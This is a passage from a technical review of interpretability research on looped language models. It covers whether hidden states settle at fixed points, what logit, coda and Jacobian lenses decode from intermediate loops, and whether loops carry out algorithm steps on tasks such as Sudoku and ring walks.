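Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, Parcae and a Llama that McLeish and colleagues had retrofitted on 256 GSM8k problems, each followed by its reference solution. For every layer $\ell$ and loop $r$, they measured the distance from the residual stream to its value at loop 128:

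$$\lVert h_{\ell,r} - h_{\ell,128} \rVert_2$$

This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so the relevant measure is how early the curve flattens. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, the distance drops quickly and stays low. Ouro's state never reaches a fixed point.

Ouro's individual steps do get smaller, but that doesn't guarantee a fixed point. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit. The 128th step is less than 0.01, but steps 65 to 128 together still add 0.69 to the total distance. A researcher who only checked the change from one loop to the next could wrongly conclude that such a state had settled.

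In the models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point. Suppose a block has two layers, where the first maps $x$ to $x/2 + 3$ and the second subtracts 2. Together they map $x$ to $x/2 + 1$, the scalar loop from above, so the state at the end of each loop settles at 2. Once it has settled, the first layer still turns 2 into 4 and the second turns 4 back into 2. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if a block leaves its input $X$ unchanged, so that $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$, then $Y = B_1(X)$ satisfies $B_1(B_2(Y)) = Y$. The block therefore repeats the same closed cycle through its layers on every loop. In an orbit, by contrast, the state at the same layer changes from one loop to the next.

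Attention settles when the state does. The layers use the same weights on every loop, so the attention pattern can change by at most a constant times the change in the state. Over the first eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to the same layer's pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, though its patterns drifted apart in later loops, well beyond the four used in training.

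### How common are orbits?

Blayney and colleagues also searched for orbits and sliders across all tokens of the GSM8k test questions. They compared each token's state after every loop with its final state, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and looked for regular waves or a steady trend in the result. The rate in Huginn depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question:

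| System prompt | Tokens with no fixed point | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| The long persona prompt from the original orbit plots | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| A short prompt about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |

In the retrofitted Llama, the share of tokens whose hidden states orbit rounded to zero under every prompt. The well-known orbit plots therefore show unusual tokens under a prompt that makes orbits unusually common. The content of that prompt seems to matter, since padding of equal length had a smaller effect.

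The exact percentages are less reliable. The researchers chose the detection thresholds by eye and warn that the figures vary with them, although orbits stayed rare under every setting they tried. Their classifier also counts a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state. That allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees, so the classifier would count a small orbit around a long vector as a fixed point. This could explain some of the gap between the two studies.

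### Why some designs settle and others don't

Real loops have a third term, the nonlinear work of attention and the feed-forward parts:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B e + \mathcal{R}(x(t), e)$$

Blayney and colleagues drop $\mathcal{R}$ and measure the spectral radius of $A$. In the retrofitted models, $A$ is the half of the injection matrix that acts on the old state. Its spectral radius was 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. In the scalar loop, a factor of 0.52 would leave about 0.14% of the initial gap after ten loops, which fits the fast settling.

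Huginn's matrix has a radius of 0.24, but the researchers caution that the equation doesn't hold for Huginn. Huginn rescales its residual stream after every layer's additions, so the old state doesn't simply pass through $A$ to the next loop. Ouro also normalises its residual stream between loops. Even for the retrofitted models, a radius below 1 doesn't guarantee stability, because the nonlinear term $\mathcal{R}$ can make the state grow. If $A = 0.5$ and $\mathcal{R}$ added $0.7x$, the state would grow by 20% per loop.

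Input injection seems to account for much of the stability. In this equation, a model without it has $A = 1$, the borderline case. Blayney and colleagues compared untrained 12-layer models with and without injection, using five random initialisations of each. No design settled without injection and most settled with it, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was still unstable. Ouro's hidden state therefore probably keeps moving for more than one reason.

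In the most direct test of the radius's effect, the researchers replaced $A$ in a 140-million-parameter Parcae with a single number $\rho$ and trained separate copies with values from 0.25 to 1. Training used 8 loops on average and at most 16. At $\rho = 1$, the residual stream kept growing when the model ran for more loops, and its next-word predictions got worse. At $\rho = 0.25$, both remained steady up to 128 loops. Because little else differed between the copies, this is much better evidence than the comparison of Huginn with Ouro, which differ in dozens of ways. But the test concerns next-word prediction in a small model, and Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether stability helps or restricts reasoning.

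### The work inside each loop

A settled loop still does something on every pass. In ordinary transformers, early, middle and late layers tend to do different jobs, which researchers call stages of inference. One measure of these stages is how widely each layer spreads its attention. Blayney and colleagues use a mixing score:

$$\text{Mixing} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{H(A_i)}{\log i}$$

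$T$ is the number of tokens, and $H(A_i)$ is the entropy of token $i$'s attention over itself and earlier tokens. The fourth token, for example, contributes 0 if it attends to only one position, 0.5 if it splits its attention evenly between two, and 1 if it attends equally to all four.

In most of the models, this score rises and falls across the layers of one loop much as it does across a whole ordinary transformer, and the pattern repeats on the next loop. The correlation with a comparable ordinary model's pattern was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Huginn's repeated normalisation is again the likely reason for its different pattern, because it prevents the very large activations that drive these stages in the other models. When the researchers removed those activations from the retrofitted Llama, it lost the usual pattern too.

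The retrofitted Llama could have inherited its stages from the original model, but Ouro and Parcae developed theirs while training with loops from the start. Each half of the larger Ouro's duplicated stack goes through the stages separately, which is a useful check on the method.

Blayney and colleagues then tested what the states contain, using ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained a linear probe at every layer of every loop to pick the right answer, and also scored the options with the logit lens. Probe accuracy generally peaks in the middle of a loop, while logit-lens accuracy rises towards its end. In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy first falls and then recovers. Each loop ends in a state close to a next-word prediction, and the early layers of the next loop turn it back into a state less like one.

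In Huginn, probe accuracy climbs steeply for about ten loops and then levels off, so those loops make the answer easier to extract. But the first few states still contain a lot of noise from the random start, and part of the climb may come from removing it. The accuracy curve can't separate this effect from reasoning. The next section looks more closely at individual loops by decoding words from them.

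### Small steps and when to stop

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, looped separate parts of one model instead of a single block. They trained a 12-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 as a pair, and layer 7 each repeat on their own. They tracked each step and the angle between consecutive steps:

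$$\Delta^{(k)} = x^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}, \qquad \cos\angle(\Delta^{(k)}, \Delta^{(k-1)})$$

Within each looped part, the hidden state's steps shrank sharply over the first five to ten loops. The jump from one part to the next was much larger than the average step inside a part. Pappone and colleagues describe this as fine refinement on top of a slower drift. They use "drift" for movement from one set of layers to another, whereas the drift in Ouro is across loops. Because that comparison uses the average step, the steps within a part could still add up to a distance similar to the jump.

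In late training, the cosine between successive steps was about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 50 to 60 degrees, so the steps still point partly the same way and the state follows a curve. The paper's description of the steps as increasingly orthogonal is therefore a bit strong.

This geometry makes it hard to decide when to stop looping. A rule based on step size can fail if the state is spiralling, because the step size may level off while the direction keeps changing. Pappone and colleagues stop when the difference between consecutive steps, $\lVert \Delta^{(k)} - \Delta^{(k-1)} \rVert$, is below a threshold twice in a row. With looser thresholds, their rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality, while the step-size rule's predictions got noticeably worse.

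Stopping the loop when the step between successive states stops changing is a useful way to save compute, but it doesn't detect a fixed point. In the scalar loop with $A = 1$, every step equals 1, so the rule would stop the loop even though the state would keep drifting forever. The study also covers only one small model and averages over tokens, which would hide rare orbits like those in Huginn.

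### Continuous thoughts as a trajectory

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, applied similar measurements to the six continuous thoughts of CODI and Coconut. They used GPT-2 Small versions and all 8,792 GSM8k problems, most of which come from the training split. Their main measure of stability compares the lengths of consecutive steps:

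$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Here $z_t$ is the $t$-th thought. The value is negative when steps shrink and positive when they grow. It stayed negative for CODI but jumped above zero at the third step for Coconut. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI behaves as a stable attractor, a region that pulls nearby states in, and that Coconut expands as it explores several paths.

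The evidence is too thin to support either conclusion. Stability depends on whether two runs that start from nearly identical states stay close together, but $\lambda(t)$ is computed from only one run. If that run takes steps of length 1, 3 and 5, $\lambda(t)$ is positive even if a second run that starts nearby stays at exactly the same distance from it. Six steps are also too few to reveal much about a long-run limit. In CODI, consecutive steps tend to point in opposite directions and the thoughts fall into two clusters, which looks more like going back and forth than settling.

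In a more direct test, the researchers added noise to the input embeddings of versions trained with SIM-CoT. Coconut's thoughts moved further in relative terms, but they attribute this to its smaller vectors.

Duraipandian and colleagues also give an inconsistent account of correct answers. In their discussion, they link success in CODI to shorter paths, but in the appendix they report that correct answers had slightly longer paths in both models. The main directions in the PCA plots separate early thoughts from late ones, but not correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers note that shrinking steps need not lead to a correct solution.

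### Training a model to settle

Several groups now design their models so that the hidden state settles at a fixed point. Huang and colleagues report that some developers use a small, fixed number of loops and don't aim for fixed points, while others train for fixed points and run many more loops.

Settling can save memory. At every loop, each token produces keys and values, the vectors that later tokens read through attention, and the model normally stores a separate set for each loop. If the states have settled, it should need only the last set. Huang and colleagues point to an experiment in which keeping only the last set barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8k but made Ouro's collapse. The experiment is a good independent check on the distance curves because it tests whether the remaining movement affects the answer.

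Whether a model settles also depends on how many loops the error signal passes back through during training. Huang and colleagues trained Huginn-style models with five loops. When the signal went back through all five, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of next-word prediction error, by over 25%. When the signal went back through only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%. Huginn's training also cut the signal short, so its fixed points may partly be a side effect of that choice.

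Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, go further and define the model's output as a fixed point. They cite the finding of Blayney and colleagues as their starting point. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer first proposes an output vector $y_0$. A smaller module $T$ then refines it, and a numerical solver looks for the vector that the module leaves unchanged:

$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0)$$

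The solver stops once another pass would change the vector by less than a set fraction. During training, the first proposal moved closer and closer to $y^*$, until the researchers could remove the solver at inference with little loss. By then the ordinary transformer was doing nearly all the computation. When such a model settles quickly, the loop has little left to do, and its trajectory would reveal hardly anything about how the model found its answer.

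### Settling on a wrong answer

A distance curve like Huginn's doesn't show that each loop adds a step of reasoning. A block that computed the whole answer in its first loop, and then only removed the effect of the random starting state, could produce much the same curve. Settling time is also a poor guide to how much calculation a question needs. Geiping and colleagues ended Huginn's looping once its word probabilities barely changed from one loop to the next. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics.

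Sudoku makes the question of correctness easier to study, because anyone can check the answer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network that repeatedly updates a hidden state and then reads a completed grid from it. It solves 55% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a very hard set. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed its state on individual puzzles and found four patterns:

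- The state reaches the correct solution within a few passes.
- It lingers near one point for many passes, then suddenly leaps to the correct solution.
- It wanders or oscillates without finding a solution.
- It settles at a fixed point whose grid is wrong.

In one puzzle of the second kind, Ren and Liu started the state from many points on a plane through the correct and the wrong fixed points. The state went to whichever fixed point was closer. Starts near the correct one reached the solution in one or two passes, while starts near the wrong one could stay stuck permanently. Ren and Liu also counted repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of the decoded grids. This count had a shallow local minimum at the wrong fixed point, so small moves away from it produced more repeats, even though a perfect grid existed further away.

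Averaging over many puzzles hides this behaviour, because HRM's mean error falls smoothly with each pass, as if the model were refining its answer. On a single puzzle, the error stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing. Their plots favour this reading, because the state hardly moves while the error is flat, whereas hidden progress towards an answer would probably change the state before the output improved.

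HRM can also leave a correct answer. On very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed at the solution only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu fixed this by adding easier versions of the training puzzles. Accuracy on the hard set rose only to 59.9%, so making the model stable at the solution did little to help it reach the solution. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when they also took majority votes over copies of each puzzle with the digits renamed and over several saved versions of the model. Renaming the digits doesn't change the puzzle, so HRM's final state depends partly on details irrelevant to the logic. Ren and Liu expect their analysis to extend to other recursive models, which would include the smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), but they tested only HRM.

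A model that stops looping when its hidden state settles can stop on a wrong answer. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) examined one such model, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM). It eventually stopped on every Sudoku-Extreme puzzle, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong. Park and Rusch also built a model that ignores certain rotations of the state when it checks for convergence. Only 0.1% of its answers were wrong, but it never met the stopping rule on 2% of the puzzles.

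Near a correct solution, FPRM's state flips back and forth, and HRM's spirals inward. Park and Rusch also tested what this oscillation does by intervening on it, which no one has yet done for Huginn's orbits. When they removed the oscillating part of the state once and let the model continue, it settled sooner and gave the same answer, so by that point the oscillation was only slowing convergence. When they kept suppressing FPRM's oscillation, starting before the decoded grid had stopped changing, accuracy fell.

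## What do intermediate loops say when decoded into words?

Huginn's intermediate loops mostly decode into guesses at the answer, with little sign of the steps leading to it. Ouro's loops sometimes decode into an intermediate fact that the question never mentions. In both models, the decoded words depend heavily on the lens and layer used.

Lu and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 loops on simple arithmetic, which gave them 68 layers to decode, counting repeats. Each of their 2,000 questions combines three one-digit numbers, as in "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" To suppress written reasoning, they told the model to return only the final answer and gave it four solved examples in that format. Huginn got 19% of the questions right. The researchers decoded every layer at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

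### Digits at one layer, nonsense at the next

Lu and colleagues checked whether Huginn's decoded guesses improve gradually from layer to layer, as GPT-2's do. At each layer, they ranked the model's final token by probability against the other tokens. Averaged over 100 questions, its rank jumped up and down once per loop. The token ranked well at most layers under the logit lens but badly at the fourth shared layer, which was the only layer where it ranked well under the coda lens.

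The top five tokens for one question after loop 16 show the same reversal:

| Shared layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

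Both lists in each row come from the same hidden state. Since this was the last loop, the coda lens at the fourth layer gives the model's actual output, and the first token of its answer was 6. A researcher who used only the logit lens at that layer would have seen "friendships" and "impulse" and might have concluded that the state held nothing about arithmetic.

After the first loop, the coda lens at the fourth layer gave the same five tokens for all three questions the paper shows: a minus sign, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The". By loop 8 it gave digits, which differed between questions.

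Part of the pattern follows from training, since the coda receives only the fourth layer's output. Lu and colleagues suggest that this output is unusual because it has to work as input to both the coda and the next loop. Each layer also settles at its own fixed point, so extra loops wouldn't make the layers' outputs more alike. None of this explains why the logit lens produces digits at the first three layers, since Huginn's output layer is also trained only on the coda's output.

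The logit-lens pattern may not hold for other kinds of text. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn's replies to eight chat prompts. From the third loop on, the lens gave the model's actual next token an average probability of only 2% to 4.5%. This probability was highest at the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues found nonsense. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues decoded only the position before a numerical answer.

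### Looking for the intermediate result

If Huginn works out 2 * 3 + 1 in two steps, 6 should rise towards the top of the decoded lists in an early loop and 7 in a later one. Lu and colleagues tested this on 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used the logit lens at the third layer and the coda lens at the fourth, and tracked the word "the" as a baseline.

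Both digits climbed quickly in the first few loops, with no delay between them, and the final result ranked ahead of the intermediate one. The other layers showed no delay either. The researchers report that the two digits swapped order around loop 6 in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the final result ranked consistently ahead. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the final result based on the intermediate one, but leave this for future work.

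The word "the" is a weak baseline for this test. By loop 8, the lenses put digits near the top because the model is about to produce a number. There are only ten digits, so the intermediate result would rank far above "the" even if the model never computed it. A digit with no role in the problem would have been a better comparison.

The test could also miss an intermediate result. Huginn might compute 5 + 1 at the closing bracket of "(5 + 1) + 1", where the researchers didn't look, and use attention to bring the 6 to the last position. Or it might do both additions in one loop, since each loop has four layers.

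The null result therefore counts against one simple hypothesis, that each partial result becomes the leading candidate at the answer position, one loop after another. Lu and colleagues accept that latent reasoning could be subtler or more distributed than their lenses can detect. They didn't train probes or intervene on the states. Sesodia and colleagues did both, and found intermediate steps in small looped models trained on a purpose-built task.

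### More loops without written reasoning

Lu and colleagues also measured how much looping helps on GSM8K when the model has to answer immediately:

| Loops | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

Increasing the loops from 4 to 32 raised correct answers from 41 to 65 out of 1,319, and further loops didn't help. With a written chain of thought and 64 loops, Huginn scored 24.87% under strict scoring, which requires a set answer format, and 38.13% under flexible scoring. Writing also gives the model many more passes through its layers, so the comparison shows only that extra loops don't replace written steps in Huginn, not what the loops compute.

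*Copied, Mixed or Computed* (2026) repeated the test on the first 200 problems and got a similar 5.5% for Huginn at 32 loops. An earlier version of its scoring program gave Huginn 0% because it required a line break after the answer, and Huginn's tokenizer merges line breaks. Ouro scored 6.5%, 20.0%, 22.5% and 23.0% after loops one to four. The large gain at the second loop may have little to do with arithmetic. Ouro's scores jump at the same point on tests such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, so stopping after one loop may simply hurt its performance in general.

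Huginn solves only 5% of these problems without writing out its steps, so it may do little multi-step latent reasoning for a lens to find. This seems to be due more to its training than to its design. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), the released Huginn could follow chains of only about 1.5 program lines with 16 or 32 loops. After the researchers trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA), it could follow chains of at least 24 lines. Decoding the improved model would be a much better test of whether reasoning steps appear in the loops.

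### Answers that change between loops

In a few small, exploratory studies, decoded answers moved from wrong to right. During a 30-hour research sprint, von Busch (2026) independently developed the coda lens and tried it on a few prompts. The write-up, BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, follows Huginn through 32 loops on 732 + 359. The correct answer is 1091, and the model's top choice for the third digit was 0 through loop 22 and 9 from loop 23 on. With only 16 loops, it would have written the wrong digit. A forgotten carry would have given 8, so the early 0 doesn't look like a half-finished addition.

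In a question modelled on PrOntoQA, the probability of the correct answer, "False", also rose over 16 loops. On a word problem about a bakery, the coda lens showed the word "adding", while the plain logit lens gave nothing readable. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows similar changes in models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In four of its five examples, the prediction moves towards the correct word as loops increase, and in the fifth it moves away from a word that was already correct.

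Applying the coda lens at the end of a loop amounts to stopping the model early, so these examples show that more loops can correct an answer, but not how. They are also hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) measured, in eight models, the loop after which the top prediction for each token of a generated answer stopped changing. In Ouro, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo-2, the top prediction was final after the first loop for 76% to 89% of tokens. Only Huginn's predictions settled gradually, with 33% of tokens final after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11 of the 16 loops. On arithmetic, Huginn's top prediction changed 1.3 times per token for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit numbers. Harder competition problems had almost no effect on the number of changes in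 any model.

These percentages understate the importance of the later loops. If a model settles 85% of tokens in its first loop, and each token is independent of the others, it will settle all the tokens in a run of 20 only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), and one wrong token can ruin a solution. When Zhu and colleagues limited the smaller Ouro-Thinking model to one loop, it solved 2.2% of the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, compared with 71.6% at four loops.

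### Tuned lenses and a close relative

Lu and colleagues used untrained lenses, so a tuned lens is a natural next step, but there is little such work on looped models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fitted tuned lenses to looped models in three size classes, based on ordinary models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The largest looped model has ten opening layers, a block of eight layers that runs twice, and ten closing layers. They trained the lenses on about 66 million tokens, then stopped the model at each depth and scored the decoded answers on 19 short tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

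This experiment measures how early an answer becomes readable. It doesn't test for intermediate results, and Kapl and colleagues caution that it can't identify the layers that compute the answer. Because it involves only two loops, it also has little bearing on a model like Huginn.

Wang and Reid fitted a related tool, the Jacobian lens, to Huginn with 16 loops and to the larger Ouro. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. The lens averages the Jacobian between an earlier state $h_v$ and a later state $h_t$ over 1,000 texts, and uses the result to carry the earlier state forward before decoding it:

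$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_v) = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_v h_v)$$

Unlike a tuned lens, this lens takes its map directly from the model's own computation. When Wang and Reid aimed it at Ouro's final state, it decoded the first three loops only as punctuation, but words appeared when they aimed a separate lens at the end of each loop. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two loops before its target. A tuned lens that maps an early loop straight to the final output could have the same problem, so its failure to decode words from a loop would be weak evidence that the loop contains none.

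With a lens for each loop, Ouro's states gave the clearest examples so far of intermediate content in words:

- For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the middle layers of loop 1 decoded as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". From loop 2 they decoded as "Italy", which the prompt never mentions.
- For 47 + 38, the state at the end of loop 2 already showed "eighty", but the full answer didn't settle in the middle layers until loop 4.
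- For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top word from the end of loop 1.

Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results like "Italy" in Huginn. On a related question about the boot-shaped country's currency before 2002, Ouro correctly named the Italian lira. Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro", and Italy hardly appeared in its decoded states. This fits the idea that Huginn's steps are missing partly because of its limited ability.

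Some evidence also suggests that the models use what the lens finds. Wang and Reid took questions the models had answered correctly and deleted the direction for the concept each question depended on. This changed 29% of Ouro's answers and 39% of Huginn's, while deleting an unrelated word's direction changed none. But the lens can only detect content that influences the target state, so it could miss an intermediate result held for later use.

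Another of Wang and Reid's experiments suggests that Huginn is unlikely to use a long chain of steps, at least on short factual questions. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable through all 16. They then took pairs of prompts that differed in one word and, partway through the loops, replaced one prompt's encoded input with the other's. The model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the switch at loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one was near the top within about four. Huginn seems to keep recomputing the answer from the question, so most of its 16 loops can't be necessary steps.

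### Are Ouro's changing answers faithful?

Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's loops are a more faithful record of its reasoning than a written chain of thought. They call a process faithful if it is procedurally correct and changing it would change the answer. They tested Ouro on Quora Question Pairs, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, so if Ouro is still working out its answer as it loops, that answer should sometimes change.

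Zhu and colleagues found that a linear probe could almost perfectly predict the eventual answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that reasons in writing. They take this to mean that the written reasoning hardly affected the answer. In the smaller Ouro, a probe on the state at the end of one loop couldn't reliably predict the next loop's answer. Across 1,000 pairs, loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer 55.1% of the time, and loops 2 and 4 did so 36.1% of the time. After loop 4, the answers almost stopped changing. The researchers conclude that Ouro updates its decision as it loops, and that the words decoded from each loop faithfully reflect its current state.

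The 36.1% agreement is well below the 50% expected if two loops guessed at random between the two possible answers. A general shift from one label to the other could produce it. For example, if loop 2 answered "true" for 80% of pairs and loop 4 for 27%, both regardless of the questions, they would agree about 36% of the time. Disagreement also doesn't show that the later answer is better, or that it depends on the earlier one.

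Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't manipulate the hidden states and used changing answers as a substitute. Wang and Reid manipulated them in the larger Ouro, replacing an intermediate concept with another and checking whether the answer changed to match. It changed in 38% of trials when they maintained the replacement through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when they replaced the concept in loop 2 alone. In the failed loop-2 trials, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop. By loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original answer ranked first again.

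Later loops can therefore undo a change that was visible in the words decoded from loop 2. Those words may accurately describe loop 2, but the researchers' own definition requires the final answer to depend on them, and it doesn't always.

### Do loops bring hidden knowledge closer to the output?

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested whether looping narrows the gap between what a probe can extract from a model's hidden states and what the model writes. They asked four Ouro models to judge whether answers to sensitive questions were safe and whether solutions to maths problems were correct. They trained linear probes to make the same judgements from the states 80% of the way through the layers, then compared the probes' judgements with the models' written ones for one to eight loops.

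The gap between the written judgements and the probes narrowed with more loops. The written judgements generally improved, but the probes slowly got worse, so part of the narrowing came from information becoming harder to extract. The probes read only one layer, and the information may have moved to another layer or taken a less linear form. Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro's states for harmful and harmless requests separated more clearly as loops increased, but they looked at requests alone, whereas Chen and colleagues used pairs of questions and answers.

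Chen and colleagues also tested whether Ouro can report on its own states. They added a vector for one of 50 concepts to a chosen loop, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The model detected injections more often when they came near the last loop, but it named the concept more accurately only when they came in the last loop itself.

Early injections did not become easier to report as more loops followed, as they should have if looping let the model inspect its earlier states. Wang and Reid's results suggest this is because later loops tend to rebuild the original content. An injection in the last loop has no later loop to undo it, and it may also push the output directly towards the concept's name. Correctly reporting a last-loop injection is therefore weak evidence that the model is aware of its own state.

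## Does each loop carry out one step of an algorithm?

In small looped models trained on tasks with known steps, the loops often work through an algorithm in order, but the number of steps per loop depends on training and can differ between two models of the same design. There is little evidence that pretrained models such as Huginn and Ouro follow a fixed schedule. Most of this research uses toy tasks because ordinary text has no correct intermediate state to compare a loop's state with.

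### What theory permits

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a looped transformer can reproduce $m$ steps of a written chain of thought in $m$ loops. Le and colleagues point out that the construction also adds $m$ token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads, so it doesn't show what looping alone can do.

A second result concerns a task called $p$-hop induction. One hop starts at a letter, finds the previous occurrence of the same letter, and moves to the letter just after it. In the sequence "c d b c a b a", the first hop starts at the final "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", the previous "b" by "c", and the previous "c" by "d", so the three-hop answer is "d".

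The obvious method makes one hop per loop, so $p$ hops take $p$ loops. In a faster method, every position finds its one-hop destination in the first loop. In the second loop, each position looks up its destination's destination, which is two hops away. The distance doubles with each later loop, so five doublings cover 32 hops. Saunshi and colleagues construct a one-layer looped transformer that solves the task in about $\log_2 p$ loops, close to the minimum possible depth.

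They also trained models on 256-letter sequences. A single layer looped six times answered 99.5% of 32-hop questions correctly, compared with 99.6% for six separate layers and 49.0% for one pass through one layer. Six loops can't cover 32 hops at one hop per loop, so the looped model must have learned a different method. The researchers didn't look inside the model to identify it.

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. If the loss covers only the final answer, a model that hops and a model that doubles can have the same loss. Training may also find neither algorithm. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that a transformer of fixed depth can compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones), yet models rarely learn a solution that works on longer strings.

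### A walk around a ring

Sesodia and colleagues looked for the steps inside trained models. Their prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. If the links include 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, a four-hop walk from node 3 visits 11, 6 and 2 and ends at 9. Training rewards only the final answer, 9, so the loss does not require the model to represent the three intermediate nodes.

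Their main looped model runs a four-layer block eight times, for a total of 32 layers. They compared it with an ordinary 32-layer transformer that has eight times as many parameters. Linear probes read the hidden state just before the answer. The table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk became decodable, in one training run of each kind:

| Model | Learning rate | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
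|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 loops | 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | 0.001 | 27 | never | never | never |
| Ordinary, 32 layers | 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, with extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the example walk, node 11 would become decodable from the looped model's state at the end of loop 2, node 6 during loop 3, and nodes 2 and 9 during loop 4. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. Without extra losses, the ordinary model solves the task only at the lower learning rate. Even then, the probes decode nothing in the first 25 layers, and the whole walk becomes decodable within the next five. The probes read only one position, so the ordinary model may have been doing useful work at other positions in the prompt before then.

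With the extra losses, the ordinary model also developed a staircase, although only two of five such runs solved the task. An ordinary transformer can therefore spread the walk over its depth, but the looped model did so without supervision of its intermediate states.

Another test used 12-hop walks, whose end point is only four hops away in the other direction. In a model with 16 loops, the probes decoded all twelve nodes on the long route with a selectivity of at least 0.92, while selectivity for the three nodes on the short route peaked at 0.29. This model followed the links along the long route. The result is also evidence against doubling, which would skip most of the nodes.

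### Fewer loops, longer strides

Sesodia and colleagues then varied the number of loops while keeping the total at 32 layers, and probed eight-hop walks. With 16 loops of two layers, the model made about one hop per loop in two of three runs and finished by loop 12. With eight loops of four layers, it averaged about one hop per loop, but took two loops to make the first hop and made two hops in a later loop. With four loops of eight layers, it made several hops in a single loop and reached the answer in the last loop.

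They conclude that the model adapts its pace to the number of loops. But a model with fewer loops also has more layers in its block, so it could complete more hops per loop simply because each loop does more work. Measured in layers, the pace hardly changes, at about three layers per hop with 16 loops and four with either eight or four loops.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a two-layer block and changing only the number of loops. In one of their tasks, the input is a list of rearrangements of four items, like instructions for shuffling four cards. At every position, the model has to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Correct answers spread from left to right as the model loops, and the researchers call the boundary between solved and unsolved positions the computation frontier. They measured how far it moves per loop:

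| Training loops for a list of $n$ | Positions per loop needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

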